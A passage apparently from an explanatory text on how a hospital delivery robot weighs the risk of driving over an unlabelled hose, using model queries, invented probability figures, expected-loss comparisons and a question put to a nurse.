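The software queries three models about whether driving over the hose could reduce the oxygen that reaches a patient's bedside. Two answer no and one answers yes. When queried about each causal link separately, all three answer that wheels flatten soft hoses and that a flattened oxygen line carries less gas. Their answers differ only on what the hose is, and more queries to the same models won't settle that.

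The ward's records contain no other encounters with this hose, but in the invented figures used earlier, one unlabelled hose in ten carries oxygen. In the worst case, the wheels would endanger the patient whenever the hose carries oxygen. β is then 0.1, and checking first has the lowest expected loss. If the hose is green, β rises to about 0.47 under the same figures. The expected loss from checking first is then 0.67, still less than that of taking the longer route.

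When the robot sends a nurse a photograph of the hose, it should ask whether blocking the hose could affect anything a patient depends on. If the nurse isn't sure, she can ask the engineers. If the robot instead asks what the hose is, she may truthfully reply that it belongs to the vacuum cleaner, and the robot will drive on. But during the repairs, blocking that hose would also cut off a patient's oxygen machine.

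If nobody replies, the robot has to choose without a check. Driving on has an expected loss of 5 and the longer route has a loss of 1, so the robot takes the longer route and the linen arrives late. The hospital should still find out later what the hose was and record the answer as the first case under unlabelled hoses.
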